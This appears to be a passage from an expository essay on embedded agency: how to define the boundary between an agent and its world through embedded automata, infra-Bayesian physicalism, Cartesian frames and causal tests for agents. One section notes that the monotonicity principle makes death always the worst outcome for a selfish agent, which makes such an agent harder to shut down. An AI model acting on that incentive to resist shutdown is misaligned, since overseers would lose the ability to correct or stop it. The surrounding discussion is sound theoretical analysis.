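Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger!*, recover the exchange of actions and observations while leaving the agent inside the universe. Their universe is *universal*, meaning that it can simulate any algorithm, and *uniformly local*, meaning that every position follows the same rule, which depends on only finitely many other positions. Conway's Game of Life has both properties. A cell's state one step ahead depends only on the 3 × 3 block around it, and its state two steps ahead depends only on the 5 × 5 block.

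They represent an agent as an *embedded automaton*, which consists of three finite sets of positions and two functions. The sets hold the automaton's input, output and internal state, respectively. One function determines the output from the input and internal state, and the other determines the next internal state.

Lewandowski and colleagues prove their main result about the boundary under one condition: for some number of steps k, the surrounding positions that determine the agent's internal state k steps later must be exactly its input positions. The automaton is then equivalent to a policy with a memory, and its environment is a *partially observable Markov decision process*, the standard model in which actions change a hidden state that the agent sees only in part. So Alexei's screen and controller can accurately describe certain cells in a universe made entirely of cells.

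The condition covers every route into the internal cells, so if a glider can hit them from behind, the cells behind them must also count as input. If the glider destroys the agent, that counts as another observation, and the agent's "internal state" is then whatever debris the glider leaves. The three sets of positions are also fixed, so the definition does not fit a heart that drifts across the grid.

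We still have to construct the function from actions to outcomes ourselves. The universe's rule takes the complete state of the grid and returns the next one. It has no separate input for an action, because the output cells are already part of the state. To find out what a different action would do, we have to overwrite the output cells, leave the rest of the grid alone and apply the rule. This is Pearl's surgery, and it is well defined here because the rule covers every possible state, including those the universe never reaches. If the grid contains a copy of the automaton, overwriting one output leaves the other as it was, so the surgery divides agent from world where two-boxers want it to.

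Lewandowski and colleagues focus mainly on a different consequence, that the agent is always smaller than its world. An automaton with ten internal cells has only 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 internal states, so if its input never changes, its behaviour must begin to repeat within 1,024 steps. Other researchers had imposed such limits by hand, but here they follow from the agent being part of the universe.

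They propose *interactivity* as a goal for such an agent. It is the length of the shortest program that generates the agent's future inputs and outputs, minus the length of the shortest program that does so when given its past ones. If these lengths are 500 and 200 bits, interactivity is 300 bits. They prove that an agent's capacity limits how much interactivity it can achieve, and that an agent pursuing an approximate version of this goal does worse if it stops learning. In their experiments, agents observed only their own actions. Deep networks with only linear layers sustained their interactivity, but ordinary nonlinear ones did not. The goal needs no external reward, but it still depends on the division between agent and world, because moving the boundary changes which inputs and outputs count.

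### An agent that has to find itself

Lewandowski and colleagues start with a list of the agent's positions, which an agent inside the universe would have to discover. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel (2021), in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, call this missing information *bridge rules*. The laws of physics do not single out any observer, so each of AIXI's hypotheses about a physical world must also specify which physical quantities are the pixels of its camera and which are the signals to its motors.

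Kosoy and Appel think that a bridge rule probably takes more bits to write down than the laws of physics. It takes about as many bits to connect an agent's observations to a random clump of dust as to a robot, so at first the agent considers both equally plausible. They also object that the agent would take seriously the possibility that throwing a towel on its camera changes the laws of physics. "All the pixels go black" is a simple event in terms of pixels, so a hypothesis in which the laws change when this happens is only slightly longer than one in which they don't.

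A bridge rule is perhaps a thousand bits long, and Solomonoff's method makes only about that many bits' worth of mistakes before it learns the rule. But Kosoy and Appel argue that practical learners may need far more data. For example, an agent that gets a reward only for entering the right password needs time that grows exponentially with the password's length.

Their own agent, which they call *physicalist*, has no bridge rule. It knows its source code and infers which programs the universe runs. The agent exists wherever the universe runs the agent's program, and its experiences are the inputs to that program. There may be one such place, several or none. Nesov wanted an agent to work out for itself where its decision matters in a closed program, and a physicalist agent has to do this for a physical world.

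### When a universe runs a program

Each of the agent's hypotheses is a joint belief about the state of the physical world and the output of every program. The *bridge transform* is a mathematical operation that uses this belief to determine which programs the world is running. Roughly, the world runs a program if the world's physical state depends on the program's output.

*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025), a later post on the theory, uses the example of 7 × 9. If the history of the world is compatible only with the answer 63, something in the world, such as a calculator or a person arranging 63 items in a grid, has computed it. If the history is just as compatible with 16 and 42, nothing in it depends on the answer, and the world has not run the computation.

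Often the dependence is partial. Suppose a program outputs 0 or 1, and the agent believes that the output affects the colour of a lamp:

| | Lamp is red | Lamp is green |
|---|---|---|
| If the program outputs 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| If the program outputs 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Overlap | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The overlap is the sum of the smaller numbers in each column, which is 0.3. This much of the lamp's behaviour could be the same whatever the program outputs. Kosoy and Appel prove that, for an agent with no idea what the output is, the bridge transform gives 0.3 as the highest probability that the program is not running. The figure would be 1 if the rows were identical and 0 if they had no overlap.

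The method does not work with ordinary probabilities. An agent that is certain 2 + 2 is 4 will find every state of the world compatible only with 4, so the universe would always count as running 2 + 2. The agent therefore needs to be uncertain about a program's output without assigning probabilities to it, which *infra-Bayesianism* allows. Kosoy describes infra-Bayesianism in AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022) as a theory for learners that cannot assume their environment is among their hypotheses. An infra-Bayesian agent has a set of probability distributions instead of one, and chooses the policy that does best in the worst case across the set.

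In the comments on the 2021 post, Kosoy says the agent must also have this kind of uncertainty about its own future acts for its counterfactuals to be meaningful, much as Spohn and Levi held for people. To evaluate a policy, the agent keeps only the possibilities in which its program's output matches the policy. In the example with the two bills, an agent that has a correct hypothesis about the money and is uncertain about its own output can keep the possibilities in which its program returns 10, and in these it gets $10. If a twin runs the same program, the twin's choice changes as well.

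The agent takes responsibility for its program's output only on histories that it has really experienced, meaning that the universe ran the program at every earlier point in the history. Without this restriction, it would also be responsible for copies started with false memories, as in updateless decision theory. Kosoy and Appel argue that it could then not trust its memory enough to learn. They call their definition of these histories tentative.

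The theory also gives the familiar answers when there is a boundary between agent and environment. If the environment is separate and runs no simulations of the agent, a physicalist agent that cares only about its own experiences gives each policy the same score as a dualistic agent would.

The designer no longer has to say where the agent is, but must still give it its own code and a fixed list of actions and observations. The formal guarantees also require that nothing corrupts the agent's memory, whereas Orseau and Ring's universe can overwrite anything. It is also unclear whether the physical world alone determines which programs it runs. If a hypothesis assumes a mathematical fact, the bridge transform always counts that fact as physically present, so which programs count as running seems to depend on what the agent knows. Kosoy and Appel suggest that the answer may still be objective,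 because an agent that has learned the fact is itself part of the physical world.

### More is never worse

With the original bridge transform, an agent can establish that a program is running but can never rule it out, because however closely the agent has studied the world, some smaller feature might depend on the program. Since the agent plans for the worst case, it acts as though running more programs could never make things worse. Kosoy and Appel call this the *monotonicity principle*.

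Kosoy illustrates it with an agent that cares only about two possible experiences, being in a red room and being in a green room. Suppose it dislikes the red room and assigns these losses, where a higher number is worse:

| Experiences the universe runs | Loss the agent assigns | Loss it acts on |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 3 | 8 |
| Red room only | 8 | 8 |
| Green room only | 0 | 5 |
| Both | 5 | 5 |

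The last column gives the worst loss among all cases that include the experiences in that row, because the agent can never rule out having other experiences as well. The agent would prefer having no experiences to being only in the red room, but it acts as though the two were equally bad.

For a selfish agent, death is therefore always the worst outcome, and an extra copy of itself never makes an outcome worse. Kosoy and Appel note that this makes it harder to get such an agent to shut down. They also find the principle odd as an account of preferences, since people can imagine worlds worse than nothing.

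*Infra-Bayesianism naturally leads to the monotonicity principle* gives a more disturbing case, in which a child will get an ice cream if the agent creates a person and tortures him for a hundred years. The agent assumes the worst about everything it has not observed, so it assumes that the insides of quarks are already full of exact copies of this person suffering the same torture. It does not assume that the ice cream already exists there too, because that would be good news. If one more identical copy of the person makes things almost no worse, the ice cream outweighs the torture and the agent accepts the offer.

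The post presents this as a serious flaw in infra-Bayesianism generally. Kosoy replied in the comments that the principle follows only if one assumes, as the physicalist theory does, that any computation might be running somewhere. The assumption ensures that hypotheses behave well when the agent moves to a more detailed description of the world. Kosoy conjectures that this is important for learning but does not know whether it is necessary.

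Kosoy and Appel considered several other responses in 2021. One was that humans may not be perfect physicalists. Another was that an agent may never be certain that death is the end, and so may rank death above the worst outcome. They also considered accepting the principle, arguing that it would seldom cause an agent serving human preferences to make serious mistakes, since the agent would have to be choosing between, say, the destruction of everything and an even worse future.

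*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, which credits Kosoy with the mathematics, removes the principle by using a "conservative" bridge transform. In effect, a program counts as running only if the hypothesis includes a reason it must run. An agent can then believe that nothing is running the red room, and act on the losses in the middle column of the table.

The drawback of the conservative transform is that learning more can bring back a possibility the agent had excluded. Suppose the agent knows nothing about a program's output or about any connection between the program and the physical world. Under the conservative transform, it concludes that the program is not running. If it then becomes certain that the output is 1, it concludes that the program is running. Under the original transform, more information can only narrow the possibilities. Kosoy and Appel mentioned a repair of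 this kind in 2021 and expected it to interfere with learning.

How well a physicalist agent learns is still an open question under either transform. Kosoy and Appel expected it to learn faster than AIXI because it needs no bridge rule, but they did not prove this. The 2025 post describes the lack of a connection to learning theory as the biggest remaining gap, and nobody has yet defined a standard of success that physicalist agents could provably learn to meet.

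## Cartesian frames: the division as a choice of description

A physicalist agent knows its own code but has to find out where in the universe that code runs. In *Cartesian Frames*, Garrabrant (2020) starts instead with complete possible worlds with no agent marked in them, and treats the division between agent and environment as one of many we could use to describe those worlds.

A *Cartesian frame* over a set of worlds W has three parts: a set A of ways the agent could be, a set E of ways the environment could be, and a function that takes one of each and returns a world in W. The name refers to Descartes, who thought the mind was separate from the body, much as the agent is separate from its environment within any one frame.

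### One set of worlds, several frames

In Garrabrant's example, a person either carries an umbrella or doesn't, and the weather is either rainy or sunny. There are four possible worlds: ur (umbrella, rain), us (umbrella, sun), nr (no umbrella, rain) and ns (no umbrella, sun). If she has to choose before she knows the weather, the frame is:

| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Umbrella | ur | us |
| No umbrella | nr | ns |

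This resembles Savage's table, but the cells contain worlds, and the frame doesn't include how likely rain is or which worlds the person prefers. If she sees the weather before choosing, she has two more options:

| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Always carry it | ur | us |
| Never carry it | nr | ns |
| Carry it only in rain | ur | ns |
| Carry it only in sun | nr | us |

We have kept the same four worlds and two columns and changed only the agent's options, from two simple acts to four policies.

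We can also exchange the rows and columns of the first table, so that the weather becomes the agent and the person becomes its environment. The definition allows this because it treats A and E alike. Or we can count the person and the weather as one agent, which gives four rows and a single column. If the agent is a bystander who can affect neither of them, the table has one row and four columns.

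### Controlling and observing

Garrabrant doesn't give the agent any inputs or outputs, and uses facts about the world in their place. A fact is a set of worlds, the ones in which it is true. For example, {ur, us} is the fact that the person has an umbrella. For any set of worlds S:

- The agent can *ensure* S if some row lies entirely inside S.
- It can *prevent* S if some row lies entirely outside S.
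- It *controls* S if it can both ensure and prevent it.
- It *observes* S if, for any two rows a<sub>0</sub> and a<sub>1</sub>, there is a row that gives the same world as a<sub>0</sub> whenever its result is in S, and the same world as a<sub>1</sub> whenever its result is outside S.

The idea behind the last definition is that an agent observes a fact if it can make any of its choices depend on that fact. In the second table, the row "carry it only in rain" agrees with "always carry it" in rain and with "never carry it" in sun. Every other pair of rows also has a suitable row, so the person observes the fact that it is raining, {ur, nr}. The first table has no row that combines "always carry it" and "never carry it" in this way, so there the person does not observe the rain.

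| Frame | Controls | Observes |
|---|---|---|
| Person who can't see the weather | Whether she has an umbrella | Nothing |
| Person who sees the weather | Whether she has an umbrella, and whether it matches the weather | Whether it is raining |
| Person and weather as one agent | Every fact | Nothing |
| Bystander | Nothing | Every fact |

The table leaves out facts that are true in all four worlds or in none. The bystander has only one row, so any conditional policy it could form is that same row. It therefore counts as observing every fact, even those it cannot see.

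Garrabrant adds a third column, in which a meteor strikes before the person is born. Every row then contains the same meteor world, so she can't prevent anything that is true in that world or ensure anything that is false in it. She therefore controls nothing, although she can still ensure that if there is no meteor, she has an umbrella. She also counts as observing the meteor, because her choice of policy makes no difference when it strikes.

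### Why no fact is both controlled and observed

Garrabrant proves that in any frame with at least one possible environment, the agent cannot both control and observe the same fact.

1. Suppose the agent both controls and observes S, and pick any environment e.
2. Because the agent can prevent S, some row a<sub>0</sub> gives a world outside S in e.
3. Because the agent can ensure S, some row a<sub>1</sub> gives a world inside S in e.
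4. Because the agent observes S, some row a copies a<sub>0</sub> when its result is in S and copies a<sub>1</sub> when its result is outside S.
5. If a gives a world in S in e, it must be the world that a<sub>0</sub> gives, which is outside S. If a gives a world outside S, it must be the world that a<sub>1</sub> gives, which is inside S. Both cases are contradictory, so there is no such agent.

In the umbrella example, row a would be the policy of leaving the umbrella at home if she is carrying it and carrying it if she is not. This policy contradicts itself, so even a person who sees the weather can't follow it, and seeing more wouldn't help. Nesov's rule, under which an agent does whatever it can prove it will not do, uses the same contradiction.

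The theorem resembles Levi's claim that deliberation crowds out prediction, but the theorem is about policies, and frames contain no beliefs. The person may be certain that she will take her umbrella, but she can't make her choice of whether to take it depend on that fact.

*Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021), an introduction for philosophers, represents Newcomb's problem as a frame. The rows are taking one box and taking both, and the columns are the opaque box being full and being empty. In this frame, the agent controls how many boxes it takes but not whether the opaque box is full, which is how two-boxers see the problem.

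If the predictor is perfect, a one-boxer can propose another frame over the same worlds. This frame has a single column, in which taking one box leads to a world where the opaque box is full and taking both leads to a world where it is empty. The agent now controls whether the opaque box is full, so by the theorem the agent cannot also observe whether it is. An agent that could do so could take both boxes when the opaque one is full and one box when it is empty, and the predictor would be wrong either way. The theorem thus limits what the agent can observe in the one-boxer's frame, but the mathematics gives no reason to prefer either frame.

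### How much detail the worlds contain

The choice of worlds matters as well as the choice of rows and columns. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine someone who may ask for chocolate or not, and who otherwise gets an apple or an orange, depending on what is available. There may also be no chocolate, so the frame has four columns: orange only, apple only, orange and chocolate, apple and chocolate. The person enjoys either fruit at level 2 and chocolate at level 3. If the worlds record only enjoyment, the columns for apples and oranges become identical and we can merge them:

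| | No chocolate available | Chocolate available |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for chocolate | 2 | 3 |
| Don't ask | 2 | 2 |

Here we lose nothing that matters to the choice, but adding detail can change what the agent counts as observing. Suppose we also distinguish worlds by which policy the person's brain followed, so that the four umbrella worlds become eight. In rain, "always carry it" and "carry it only in rain" used to lead to the same world, but now they lead to different ones, even though she has an umbrella in both. No row can now match "always carry it" in rain and "never carry it" in sun, because each world identifies a single policy. By Garrabrant's definition, she no longer observes the weather, although she looks out of the same window and acts as she did before.

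This is a particular problem for an embedded agent, because her inner workings are part of the world. If the worlds describe everything, and every policy leaves a trace in them, she observes nothing that varies. To say that she sees the rain in the ordinary sense, we have to leave her brain out of the description, much as Savage had to leave the act out of the states.

### A frame with a hole in it

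To relate two frames over the same worlds, Garrabrant uses *morphisms*. If C has agent A and environment E, and D has agent B and environment F, a morphism from C to D is a pair of functions. One of them, g, turns each option in A into an option in B. The other, h, goes the opposite way and turns each environment in F into an environment in E. Writing · for the function that gives the worlds of C and ⋆ for the one that gives the worlds of D, the two must satisfy

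a · h(f) = g(a) ⋆ f   for every a in A and every f in F.

We can think of a morphism from C to D as an interface that lets C's agent act in D's environment. It translates each choice of C's agent into a choice for D's agent, and each of D's possible environments into one of C's. The equation requires that combining the original choice with the translated environment in C gives the same world as combining the translated choice with the original environment in D.

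For example, a morphism goes from the frame in which the person can't see the weather to the one in which she can. It maps "umbrella" to "always carry it" and "no umbrella" to "never carry it", and leaves the weather unchanged. No morphism goes in the other direction, because "carry it only in rain" leads to ur or ns, and no row of the smaller frame contains both. Garrabrant interprets a morphism from C to D as meaning that D's agent is at least as strong as C's.

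A later post in the series, *multiplicative operations on cartesian frames*, uses morphisms to define a frame that it describes as "D with a C-shaped hole in it", written C ⊸ D:

- Its agent chooses a morphism from C to D.
- Its environment supplies an option for C's agent and an environment for D.
- The resulting world is the one we get by passing the option through the morphism and into D's environment, which is g(a) ⋆ f.

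The post compares this to a football team with one player removed. The rest of the team has to deal with whatever that player does, as well as everything the whole team used to face. So the player has moved from the agent to the environment.

In the umbrella example, let C be the frame of the person who can't see the weather, and let D be the frame that treats the person and the weather as one agent. D has four rows, one for each world, and a single column.

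1. A morphism from C to D has to match D's single column with one of C's, so h picks either rain or sun.
2. If h picks rain, the equation forces g to turn "umbrella" into ur and "no umbrella" into nr.
3. If h picks sun, g must turn them into us and ns.
4. There are therefore exactly two morphisms, one for each kind of weather, and these are the options of the new frame's agent.
5. The new frame's environment consists of the person's two options, since D's single column adds nothing.

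| | Person carries umbrella | Person carries none |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | ur | nr |
| Sun | us | ns |

This is the first table with its rows and columns exchanged. Removing the person from an agent that includes everything leaves the weather, with her choice unspecified. The post proves that this always happens when D is an agent that can bring about any single world it chooses.

Demski and Garrabrant's hole thus has an exact mathematical definition. But we needed the frame C to construct it, and C already lists the person's options and the world each would lead to in each kind of weather. We can therefore calculate what remains after we remove an agent, provided we already know which agent we are removing.

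### Joining agents together

We can also move the boundary outwards so that the agent is a group. In an example from *multiplicative operations on cartesian frames*, Jack, Kate and Luke vote on whether to have a party. If the worlds record who votes for it, Luke's frame has two rows for his vote and four columns for the votes of Jack and Kate. The frame for Jack and Kate as a team has four rows and two columns, and is Luke's frame with agent and environment exchanged.

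The calculation changes if the worlds record only whether the party happens, which is decided by majority vote. Jack and Kate now have identical frames. Each frame has three kinds of environment: the party doesn't happen whatever the person does, it happens if and only if the person votes for it, or it happens regardless. Joining these two frames gives a team with six columns instead of two. In one of the extra columns, the party doesn't happen even when both Jack and Kate vote for it, which is impossible under majority rule.

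The extra columns appear because the less detailed frames would be the same under another voting system, in which a coin toss may let a single voter decide instead of the majority. In the impossible column, Luke is that voter and votes against. So even accurate frames for two agents can fail to determine how the agents fit together in one world, and finding out requires going back to the more detailed worlds.

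### What the frames leave out

Garrabrant and colleagues take it as their "most fundamental building block" that an agent can freely choose from a set of actions, but do not ask where the set comes from. An embedded agent such as Emmy will take only one action, and the theory gives her no method for finding the other rows of her frame or the worlds that belong in them.

The five-and-ten problem shows how much this leaves undecided. An agent that reasons sensibly about the two bills and an agent with a spurious proof can each write down a frame with a single column:

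| | Sensible frame | Spurious frame |
|---|---|---|
| Take the $5 | Agent gets $5 | Agent gets $5 |
| Take the $10 | Agent gets $10 | Agent gets $0 |

Both frames satisfy the definition. We can rule out the spurious frame by excluding every world that conflicts with the code of U(). But if we hold the agent's code fixed too, only one world is left, and an agent in a frame over one world controls nothing. Whoever chooses the set W for a Cartesian frame must therefore already have decided what stays fixed when the agent acts differently.

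The theory is meant to describe what agents could do and leaves what they should do for later, so this isn't a failure by its own standard. Garrabrant and colleagues list probabilities over environments as future work, and without them we can't state that an agent maximises its expected utility. The theory does add a way to describe several divisions of the same worlds and work out how they are related, whereas AIXI and Savage's cook each came with a single division built in.

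### Whether the world favours one division

Abel and colleagues deny that any fact about the world makes one of the many possible divisions between agent and world the right one. They start from a common account of agency, in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adjusts what it does to pursue that goal. They argue that we can't check any of these four conditions without first making a choice that the system itself does not determine.

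The paper's main example is a thermostat. We can draw its boundary in several places, for example around the sensor and switch alone or around the heater too. Whether it is the source of its actions depends on which causes we include in our model. A bird is clearly the source of its wingbeats, and a wall knocked down by a wrecking ball is clearly not the source of its fall, but the thermostat's case is less clear. We also need a standard for what counts as having a goal, since we can describe any behaviour as pursuing one. Whether the thermostat adjusts to its surroundings depends on what counts as adjusting. It turns the heater on when the room gets cold, which is enough if any change in output counts, but not if the rule itself has to change, because it always responds to the same temperature in the same way.

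Jiang (2019), in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, shows numerically how the choice of boundary can matter. Programs that learn to play video games often shrink the screen image before processing it, and we can count this step as part of either the agent or the environment. In Jiang's minimal example, a learner has only one possible action, which yields a reward of 1 in situation A and 0 in situation B. The two situations are equally common and the learner can't distinguish them, so it estimates the action's value as 0.5.

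| | If what hides the difference is in the agent | If it is in the environment |
|---|---|---|
| Situations the agent faces | A and B | One, with a random reward |
| True value of the action | 1 in A, 0 in B | 0.5 |
| Error in the learner's estimate | 0.5 in each situation | None |
| Average reward that a standard theorem guarantees | At least −0.5 | At least 0.5 |
| Average reward it really gets | 0.5 | 0.5 |

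The first guarantee is trivial, because no reward is below zero. The learner, its data and its earnings are the same in both columns, but a theorist would call its estimate perfect in one and badly wrong in the other.

The best policy can also change with the boundary. In another of Jiang's examples, simplified here, a task ends with a choice between two buttons, only one of which gives a reward. Earlier actions can raise the chance that it is the left one from a half to nearly certain. These actions don't matter if the boundary lets the agent see which button gives the reward, because it then always chooses correctly. If the agent can't see this, they are all that matters. A learner that can't see which button gives the reward would therefore gain nothing from imitating an expert who can.

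Jiang also identifies quantities that do not depend on the boundary. Anyone can estimate the average reward of a fixed policy by running it many times and adding up the rewards, without deciding where the agent ends. Many learning algorithms also behave the same way wherever we draw the boundary, because it is only in our description of them.

### Looking for agents by experiment

The causal tests of Kenton and colleagues seem to offer a more objective method, since they identify an agent by whether it changes its policy when the effects of its actions change. In their example of the mouse on the ice, the experimenter distinguishes ordinary variables, such as where the mouse ends up, from *mechanism variables*, which describe the rules behind them. The chance of slipping and the mouse's policy are both mechanism variables. Changing a mechanism over many trials gives the mouse time to learn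 about the change, whereas moving the mouse once by hand does not.

The same experiments can distinguish what the mouse wants from what it uses only as a means. Normally, the mouse adapts if the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse usually slides the wrong way. But if the experimenter stops the mouse's position from affecting whether it gets the cheese, the mouse no longer adapts to the ice. It therefore cared about its position only as a way to get the cheese.

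The answer still depends on which variables the model includes. Kenton and colleagues consider an *actor-critic* system, a common design in machine learning. The critic predicts how much reward each action will bring, and the actor chooses the action with the highest prediction. When the model includes all the variables, their method finds two agents with different goals. The critic's goal is to make accurate predictions, and the actor's is to get a high score from the critic. With fewer variables, the method finds a single agent whose goal is to get reward. Kenton and colleagues regard both descriptions as accurate, though one is more detailed.

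They also describe a third diagram that looks reasonable, in which the critic is an agent and the actor is just a mechanism. Someone using it would wrongly conclude that the system isn't trying to influence its reward. Their experiments would expose the error by showing that the actor adapts when the critic's scores change. So some descriptions of the system are mistaken, even though more than one is acceptable.

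*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) objects that Kenton and colleagues never define what makes a variable a mechanism. We can write essentially the same causal model with or without mechanism variables, and their algorithm finds an agent only in the version with them. Kenton and colleagues have a partial answer for systems that face the same task repeatedly, since a change that lasts through every trial is different from a change in one trial. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* instead drops the distinction between mechanisms and other variables, and measures how well a supposed goal predicts what the system does. That removes one choice, but somebody still has to decide which variables go into the model.

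### Relative but not arbitrary

Abel and colleagues' examples show that we often have several reasonable options when choosing a frame, which is weaker than their claim that the choices behind a frame are arbitrary. The term "reference frame" comes from physics, where a passenger walking through a moving train has one speed relative to the carriage and another relative to the track. Once we choose a frame, the speed is a fact that anyone can measure, and a simple rule converts it to the other frame.

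We have no general rule for converting one description of agency into another, though morphisms supply one for some pairs of Cartesian frames. In many cases, facts can still show that a description is wrong. Given a list of variables, for example, experiments can show that a diagram of an actor-critic system is false. The hardware also limits where we can usefully draw the boundary between agent and world. Jiang points out that we could always treat a game's random number generator as part of what the agent observes. The game would then contain no chance, and the best policy would require knowing every random event in advance. No real player knows this, so the boundary is useless for judging or advising one.

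An agent's frame can also be wrong about money. In the case of the two bills, a single trial would refute the spurious frame, so the two frames are not equally good, even if the agent never runs the trial.

Experiments help less in Newcomb's problem. If the predictor is perfect, a one-boxer and a two-boxer expect the same results from every trial. They disagree only about whether the frame should include a world in which the agent takes both boxes and the opaque one is full. Neither expects anyone to observe this world, so repeating the game cannot show which frame an agent should use.
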